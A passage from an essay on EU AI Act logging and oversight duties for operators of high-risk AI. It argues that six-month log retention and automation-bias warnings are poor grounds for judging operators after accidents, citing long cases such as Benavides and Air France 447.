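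The awareness duty could count against operators, because after an accident a lawyer could show the training slide on automation bias and argue that the operator had been warned. But the experiments with jurors suggest that knowing about a bias doesn't enable people to avoid it. A court should ask what the warning enabled the operator to do differently in the time available.

Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to log events automatically, and Article 26 requires the organizations that use them to keep the logs they control for at least six months. These provisions do not generally require a record of what the operator saw, how many other alerts came in, or how colleagues responded, so an organization could comply with them and still lack most of what a fair reviewer would need.

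None of these duties applies yet. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026) reports that an amendment postponed the rules to 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of how people use them, and to 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI in products that EU safety law already covers. Cars and aircraft have their own EU legislation, so the Act's oversight and logging duties do not apply to them directly.

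Six months is also a short time to keep evidence. The jury in *Benavides* gave its verdict more than six years after the crash, and the French appeal court convicted Airbus and Air France almost 17 years after flight 447 crashed. An organization that wants its operators to get a fair hearing should keep the logs for as long as anyone could bring a claim or a charge. It should also keep a sample of logs from uneventful shifts for comparison.
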